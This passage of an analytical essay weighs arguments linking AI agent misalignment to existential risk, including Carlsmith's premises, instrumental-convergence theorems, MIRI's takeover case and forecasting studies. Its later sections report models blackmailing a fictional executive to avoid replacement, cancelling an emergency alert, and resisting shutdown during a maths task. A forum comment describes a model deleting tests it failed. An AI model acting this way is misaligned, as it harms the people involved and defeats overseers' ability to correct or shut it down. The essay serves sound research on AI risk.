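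Häggström doesn't expect reflection to change the machine's goal either. A machine deciding whether to give up paperclips for ecosystem preservation needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It would switch only in unusual cases. His example is a more powerful AI that captures the machine and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changes its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine doesn't.

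Häggström admits that his defence could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he concedes that his reasoning is a little circular, because it presupposes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He adds that the Tall Order would not guarantee anyone's safety. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a superintelligence might have good moral reasons to replace people with something that feels more pleasure.

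Häggström's argument about validity is stronger. A system can think about a wide range of things and still use all of that thinking to pursue one goal, so "general" and "instrumental" need not be different kinds of intelligence. But Müller and Cannon are right that the standard argument depends on the goal staying fixed while the rest of the system's thinking expands. Bostrom and Häggström both state this assumption and give reasons for it, so it is disputed rather than unstated. The assumption is also less natural for language models, which may pursue different aims in different conversations.

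Neither paper examines closely whether intelligence brings power. Premise 1 includes the loss of control, on the ground that more intelligent things are hard to control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records four speakers making a similar argument, that a vastly more intelligent entity could predict and exploit people, who therefore couldn't control it. The complaint about missing material conditions is strong here, because the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises about what the entity can reach. For example, a brilliant prisoner may understand the guards far better than they understand him and still be unable to leave.

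Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but still think highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also say they could be wrong about the argument, and that the stakes justify more work on it.

### Who "humanity" is

Who counts as "humanity" matters more for smaller harms than for extinction. An agent that deletes a company's records harms the company and its customers, and may help its competitors. It would be odd to call this a conflict between AI and humanity.

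AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that works on the social effects of automated systems, is mainly concerned with who gets to decide about AI. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Angela Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that people who regard superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it with human values, when they should ask which systems the public wants and who should develop them. They also think the focus on extinction only looks neutral. Almost everyone opposes extinction, but not everyone accepts that even a 1 per cent chance of preventing it outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive now. Many rights-based theories of ethics rule out such trade-offs.

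AlgorithmWatch prefers to assess how particular systems affect fundamental rights in particular places. When it studied elections in Germany and Switzerland, for example, it found that language models' safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A global average could easily miss such a failure.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation about future lives, but it is much weaker against someone who fears extinction because it would kill the people alive now, whose right to life is as basic as any other right.

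Defenders of the link disagree about how to treat differences in values. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) says openly that there is no reason to expect a consensus on what would be good for humanity. Bostrom is less careful in a passage from his 2014 book that Häggström quotes. It considers the possibility that only pleasure matters morally, and proposes using almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure while people keep the Milky Way. The passage begins "Suppose that we agreed", but Bostrom doesn't say there who "we" are or how billions of people could agree to this, so in this case the assumption that humanity is one party really is unstated.

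### What could carry a local failure to the whole world

A misaligned agent in one company can do only so much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds no universal sequence from capability to existential harm. The outcome may depend on how a system's capability combines with its autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. The paper also requires anyone arguing for an existential risk to explain how humanity would permanently lose its options. For catastrophes on the scale of civilisation, it calculates the existential part of the risk as

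p × (1 − Q)

where p is the probability of such a catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity would still avoid every existential outcome after one. If p were 10 per cent and Q were 90 per cent, for example, the result would be 1 per cent. Misbehaving agents may be evidence that p is higher than people thought. They reveal much less about Q, which depends on whether the survivors could recover and keep control of their future.

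Critics of existential-risk arguments also assume that local failures can grow. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could erode democracy, leading to failures of coordination and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this path to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as AI misalignment. They may be right, but each step needs the same kind of support that they demand from others.

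El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nothing observed so far would turn present failures into extinction. He takes Good and Bostrom's sequence, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and compares each step with events from 2023 to 2025. He finds no system that kept improving itself without human direction. By his figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks and misaligned superintelligence as speculative, and wants governments to address the observable ones.

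Some of this evidence is weak. No model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. El Louadi gives no source for his claim that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. His evidence ends in November 2025, and AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research. Bostrom's account gave little reason to expect an intelligence explosion by that date, because people were still doing most of the work of improving AI. El Louadi accepts that smooth progress up to 2025 does not rule out later acceleration.

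His two classes are still useful because they separate harms people can already measure from harms that depend on a forecast. He also calls the existential thesis an ideological distraction from corporate power, although Hoes and Gilardi (2025) concluded that existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms.

### MIRI's answer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide ban on the development of superintelligence, has set out the case for the link at length. MIRI's *The Problem*, which it put online in 2025, gives the following steps:

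- AI will not stop at the human level, because computers have large advantages in speed and memory and developers can quickly redesign software.
- A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because solving problems over a long period amounts to much the same thing.
- Its goals will probably be wrong, because developers train systems by their visible behaviour and cannot reliably choose or check the goals behind it.
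- With the wrong goals, it will have reasons to take resources and remove possible rivals, and it will be able to do so.

MIRI writes that an AI that treats human interference as an obstacle may be only "a nuisance" while it is less intelligent than people, but becomes "an enormous problem" once it is more intelligent. The tendency stays the same while the ability to act on it grows, so this explanation of scale does not depend on small failures accumulating. On this view, agentic misalignment and existential risk have the same source, and it makes little sense to study them separately.

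MIRI illustrates how intelligence could bring power by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow the scientists down, but expects them to find quicker methods, such as working with tiny machines or engineered microorganisms.

Critics often ask for a more detailed story than this. Grey and Segerie explain why one is hard to give. A weaker player facing the chess program Deep Blue can be confident of losing without being able to predict the winning moves, which they call "Vingean uncertainty". But chess players start with equal pieces and follow fixed rules, while an AI system starts with whatever access people give it. MIRI answers that developers could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it underground without a network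 connection, but it would then be useless, and people build AI because they want it to affect the world. MIRI therefore does consider at least one of the social conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing from the papers they reviewed.

MIRI doesn't assume that superintelligence is inevitable or that humanity acts as one. It points out that reckless projects can continue even if a cautious one stops, which is why it wants an international "off switch" for advanced AI development. It considers whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds a superintelligence irrelevant, because everyone would die in either case. MIRI also treats the question of whose values the system should have as secondary, since it thinks developers are far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose.

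MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond strongly. Loi and colleagues warn against treating this kind of number, a personal judgement about something unprecedented, as a measurement. The estimate is also much more confident than Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that it is hard to be very sure either that the danger from misaligned, power-seeking AI is great or that there is no such danger.

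The best evidence of an unstated assumption in MIRI's case comes from readers who share much of its concern. In comments on the forum LessWrong, some of them objected that *The Problem* depends on AI advancing very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, without making this clear. One thought that three years with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A commenter who defended the document's basic point conceded that it was "decidedly hyperbolic" to claim that AI vastly outperforms people almost as soon as it can do a task at all.

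Another defender argued that slow progress would not remove the main difficulty, and compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, lessons learned from a harmless baby must work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. A critic agreed that the two situations differ but asked which differences matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

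One participant complained that Sonnet, an Anthropic model already in use, was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of rewriting the code, and took this as a sign that current safety techniques were already failing. The critic replied that developers might find techniques that worked against such cheating and kept working as AI slowly became more capable, in which case they would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. If the critic is right, the results of developers' attempts to stop the cheating are better evidence about existential risk than the cheating itself.

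## Carlsmith's six premises and the step from power-seeking to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the whole argument into six premises and gives each a probability. He wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on existential risk. Because he wrote the argument out in full, complaints about unstated assumptions are easier to settle, and readers can see where he thinks harm from misbehaving agents would become a threat to humanity's future and how likely he considers that step.

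### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also plan in pursuit of objectives and model the world well enough to predict what power over people would get them. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He worries that some will seek power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives. The premises describe what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

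| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
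| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument concerns only agentic misalignment up to premise 4, in which power-seeking AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Humanity could recover from damage on that scale. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Existential risk begins with premise 5, in which people permanently lose control, and premise 6 adds the judgement that this loss would ruin humanity's future.

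The arithmetic for the first four premises is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Multiplying by the last two gives his overall estimate:

0.135 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure of this kind at about 13.5 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent. By his estimates, humanity would still have a 62 per cent chance of avoiding the existential catastrophe if the trillion-dollar failure happened. An office agent that lies about a failed test does far less damage than premise 4 describes. It is mostly relevant to premise 3, as a small piece of evidence about how hard it is to remove unwanted tendencies from a useful system.

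The estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so making agents safer also reduces the existential risk. If better training halved the probability of premise 4 and changed nothing else, the final figure would also halve, to about 2.6 per cent. But the other probabilities might also change. A safeguard that stopped only clumsy agents would prevent many expensive failures, but the remaining failures would involve the most capable agents and be more likely to end in disempowerment.

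### From expensive failures to a loss of control

Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because getting and keeping power is harder than seeking it. A system that seeks more computing power has to hack, buy or rent it, often in competition with others. Developing new weapons can require laboratories, workers and experiments, which are hard to hide. People would probably also have much better defences than they had in 2021, including other AI systems.

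He also expects people to react to failures. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large drop in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. A series of frightening AI failures could similarly lead to product recalls, new laws and even global bans.

This correction might come too late if AI systems improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures. It might also fail if safer systems cost more or performed worse, since careless developers would then have an advantage. Carlsmith finds the example of climate change sobering, because a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later. Something like Bostrom's treacherous turn could also come years after deployment, once other failures had weakened society enough to make a bid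 for power worth the risk.

Carlsmith thinks this active resistance distinguishes misaligned agents from most dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up.

AI systems could disempower humans collectively, without any single system taking over the world as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no one person rules the world. Bales and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so AI systems that cooperated might gain a lot of power through their numbers.

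Such arguments tend to make three assumptions, and Carlsmith relies least on the one about intelligence. He calls intelligence "highly multi-dimensional", and his argument requires only systems that are good at particular tasks that bring power. He also questions the usual comparison with apes, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The assumption that failures grow into global ones is his premise 5, which he gives a 60 per cent chance of being false. He treats humanity as one party mainly when he describes the outcome. He allows that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems. He objects only to systems forcing this on them, which still leaves open the question of which people would choose.

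### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Some critics worry that arguments with many steps produce estimates that are too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain and the effect compounds with each step. A forecaster who never went above 90 per cent for any step could give a six-step argument at most 53 per cent, however strong it was. If the same argument were divided into three steps, the limit would be 73 per cent.

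Forecasters may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment would probably have proved harder, and governments less competent, than many people now expect. Premise 5 would then be more likely than it seems today. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

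Carlsmith acknowledges all of this. He treats the product as a lower bound and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also tried a version with three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew the answer from the longer version. He notes that a shorter argument can cause the opposite error by hiding how many things have to happen.

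Uncertainty about each probability matters more than the number of steps. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also admits that the people he discusses these issues with most are far more worried about them than average.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises, so it doesn't show what changed his mind. Expecting powerful systems sooner probably doesn't fully explain the increase, because even if premise 1 were certain, his other original numbers would give only about 8 per cent.

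### Three claims about power

Carlsmith's case for premises 3 and 4 draws on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that some means, such as resources, help with almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case requires a much stronger claim than the one its defenders usually support. Applied to power, the claims he distinguishes are:

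- Goal Realization: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would suffer permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment.

Goal Realization is only about what would be useful. Even this needs some explanation, since Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

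Goal Pursuit is stronger because it predicts what agents will do. An agent with several goals may refuse an action that would advance one of them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent may also decide against seeking power because of what it would have to give up. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

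Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim because it specifies how much power agents will pursue. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation, and a superintelligence might not face that threat.

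Carlsmith can reply that he doesn't need all of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fourth premise is about some deployed systems rather than a wide range of possible agents, and his fifth is about their combined effect. Few people try to rule the world, but some have, and a developer could run millions of copies of one badly flawed system. Even so, we can't conclude from the usefulness of power alone that any system will seek it on this scale. We would also need to show that training is likely to produce systems with goals that lead them to do so.

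The usual argument for this is that training often instils the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that it does to some extent. One simulated agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening humanity. The argument requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment.

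Thorstad doubts that errors will grow to that size in systems that understand human instructions well. Using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer when asked, but a conversation can't settle whether an agent would act on that answer in the middle of a long task.

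### A theorem about rooms and shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider agents in simple mathematical environments. An environment consists of states, moves between them, and a reward for being in each state. In their main example, which Thorstad describes in terms of rooms, an agent makes one choice that it can't reverse:

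- Shutdown is a single state, in which the agent stays for ever.
- The left room has two states beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in one of them, but whenever it visits the other it has to come straight back.
- The right room also has two states beyond its entrance, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across a range of possible goals:

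POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward an agent would get by starting in state s and always choosing optimally. R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the definition subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

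Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average. In the right room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. The left room is in between, at about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because it has one state where the agent can't stay.

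Shutdown is still the best choice for some agents. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 3 in the shutdown state, 2 in each of the two states of the left room, and 1 in each of the two states of the right room. If it is patient, it will shut itself down. Swapping the shutdown reward with one from the right room would make the agent go right instead. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards and any degree of patience, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour going right as favour shutdown. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

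The theorem doesn't assume a survival instinct, so it is a reply to people who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from imagining machines as human. Shutdown is less often optimal only because it offers fewer options. But the theorem is about agents that always choose optimally, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

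Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. But Turner has also argued that trained systems don't generally optimise reward. Rewards shape what a system does during training, but they need not become its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) acknowledges this in an otherwise favourable account of the proofs.

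### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's "premise shifting" objection is that the theorem supports a different claim from the one Carlsmith's argument requires. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't just switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent was trying to do so. Power in the theorem is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales. A defender could answer that even this agent might come into conflict with people who wanted to switch it off, but that conflict might go no further than the agent arguing with them or hiding a copy of itself.

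The "threat durability" objection is that a danger matters less if developers can easily fix it. Thorstad imagines such a fix, which replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can never leave. Every state in Dreamland leads directly to every other, and each represents a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

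Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would realise that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown loses its support.

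The best reply is probably that options matter only when an agent's goals distinguish between them. Developers mostly reward effects on the outside world, such as working code, and an agent that cares about working code gains nothing from counting sheep in different ways. It would have a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This reply saves the conclusion by adding an assumption about the goals that training produces, so the conclusion no longer rests mainly on the theorem.

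Thorstad's last objection is that the rearranged rewards are what he calls motivationally inert. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, though most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes. But it isn't just luck that he has the values he does, and adding more possible crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

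This is a strong objection to treating an AI system's goals as a random draw. It is less reassuring about trained systems, because it depends on training being a reasonably good moral education. *The Veto Variable* cites results that come closer to real training, including experiments with agents in small simulated grids and proofs about learned goals, which rely on assumptions about the goals that training allows. But it leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss.

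### What random desires would favour

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks what rationality alone would lead her to do. If Sia has n options, he counts one as convergent when she has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it. This is a low bar, since with ten options, one could be convergent even if Sia had an 89 per cent chance of choosing something else.

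Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. For example, if Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Having more choices later can also be a reason to leave people alone, since, as Thorstad notes in citing Gallow, disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

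Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that a superintelligence is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. One could reply that resources become more useful over a long series of decisions, because an agent that gains control early can use it later. In an online discussion of this reply, Gallow distinguished an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it from one that decides again at each step. He said he was not at all confident about what randomly chosen desires would favour in the case under discussion.

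More importantly, Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results depend on the random draw. The goals of real systems will reflect human intentions, training methods and technical limits. A system trained to run a profitable business might find resources useful much more often than Sia would, while one trained to answer questions might hardly need them. The same reply weakens Bostrom's argument to the extent that his argument relies on what is useful for goals in general. Gallow thinks that understanding the dangers of AI will take less speculation and more empirical work.

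### Whether evidence of dangerous autonomy would change minds

If empirical work is what matters, people who disagree about existential risk should be able to name findings that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, researchers brought together 22 people to try this. They published the outcome in March 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises it. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped to find the concerned participants.

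After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the two groups still disagreed. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, partly because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

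These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as a world population below a million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI control wouldn't count, though it would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise.

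The participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of such capabilities. The concerned participants would be less worried if several more years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

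Even so, the answer was expected to reduce the gap between forecasts only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 for the median pair of participants, or by about 5 per cent. This is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was, so a surprising answer could have a bigger effect.

Any finding the sceptics considered fairly likely, though, could change their forecasts only slightly. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, and the chance of some finding at 30 per cent, can't consistently raise the first figure above 0.4 per cent when the finding comes in. A jump to 10 per cent would be consistent only if the forecaster had given the finding a chance of 1.2 per cent or less. Someone who already expects agents to misbehave in tests therefore has little reason to change their forecast of extinction when agents do.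 The METR question was also partly about ability, and an agent that can copy itself may never do so unless somebody asks it to.

The deeper disagreement was about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent.

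Most of the study's questions don't resolve until 2030, but there is some later evidence from the larger tournament that preceded it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament also did not materially change either side's views. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This is a reason to doubt their longer timelines for AI, but it is weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, which also depend on what goals AI systems develop and how well people respond to early failures.

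## The blackmail and shutdown experiments of 2025

The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would influence them more than theory. Two experiments in 2025 looked to some readers like such demonstrations. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI models would blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some models kept working on a task after a warning that their next step would shut them down. Both experiments bear more directly on how companies should train and supervise agents than on whether AI will end humanity's future.

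### Blackmail at a fictional company

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In their first experiments, Claude oversaw the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, by the legal scholar Salib (2025), describes the main scenario, in which the researchers gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, along with the company's email archive and the ability to send messages. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, it could also learn that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind. In one run, Claude threatened to expose the affair and wrote: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this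 information remains confidential."

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

Most news coverage gave only the first five rates. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) calls DeepSeek-R1's 79 per cent the lowest, but it was the lowest of only five models. The three low rates come from Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The researchers adapted the test for those three models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with the others, but they suggest that some leading models rarely resorted to blackmail.

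Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour, VentureBeat reports. To test goal conflict alone, the researchers had an apparent competitor ask the model for confidential plans after the model's company had changed direction. They made clear that nobody would replace the model for refusing. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time. Salib gives rates from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. With neither pressure, the only misbehaviour was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick in a hundred runs.

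The results of the test of replacement alone only partly fit Bostrom's theory. The researchers told models that their successor would have the same goal, and some still turned to blackmail. Bostrom thought a machine would care more about keeping its goal than about surviving, so a model that cared only about its goal should have accepted a successor that shared it. Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify Kyle's claim about the successor, which is consistent with the theory. But it also wrote that "self-preservation is critical", and a model trained on a lot of fiction about threatened machines might write this whatever its goal.

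In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

### A threat to employers

Lynch and colleagues gave their paper the subtitle *How LLMs could be insider threats*. An insider threat is a danger to an organisation from someone it trusts, and they compare a misaligned agent to a trusted colleague who starts working against the company. They recommend precautions familiar from corporate security: a person should approve irreversible actions, agents should see only the information they need, and companies should assign goals carefully and monitor agents' reasoning. Rivasseau, who tested whether agents would help a criminal employer, accordingly describes the study as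 research on risks to companies that use AI.

A model that blackmailed Kyle to keep serving American interests was siding with some people against others, so the experiments don't pit AI against humanity either.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", and that the results had to be visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026). This aim helps explain why the scenario included an affair and a five o'clock deadline. It doesn't make the results false, but it is a good reason not to treat a blackmail rate of 96 per cent as a forecast of what office agents will do.

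Lynch and colleagues didn't present it as one. In a passage that Nolan quotes, they say they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. They called the oxygen scenario "extremely contrived". In June 2025, before the incidents of 2026, they knew of no such case in real use. Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely prevented current systems from taking such actions, and his co-author Benjamin Wright said they had left out safeguards such as monitoring. They also tried telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage. This reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent in the case that VentureBeat shows, which is still far too high to rely on instructions alone.

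Salib is less reassured by the caveats. He argues that the dilemma is common because companies replace AI models all the time. But it is much less common for the outgoing model to both hold a secret about the person in charge and have no other way to object.

The models may also have realised that the story was invented. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use than in the laboratory. That could be right, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led Claude to believe the story in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely.

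### Models that keep working after a shutdown warning

Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a more mundane task, solving a list of maths problems and running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

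He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had instructions to finish the task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it. The effect of clearer instructions is more informative:

- When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.
- When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs.
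- When the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

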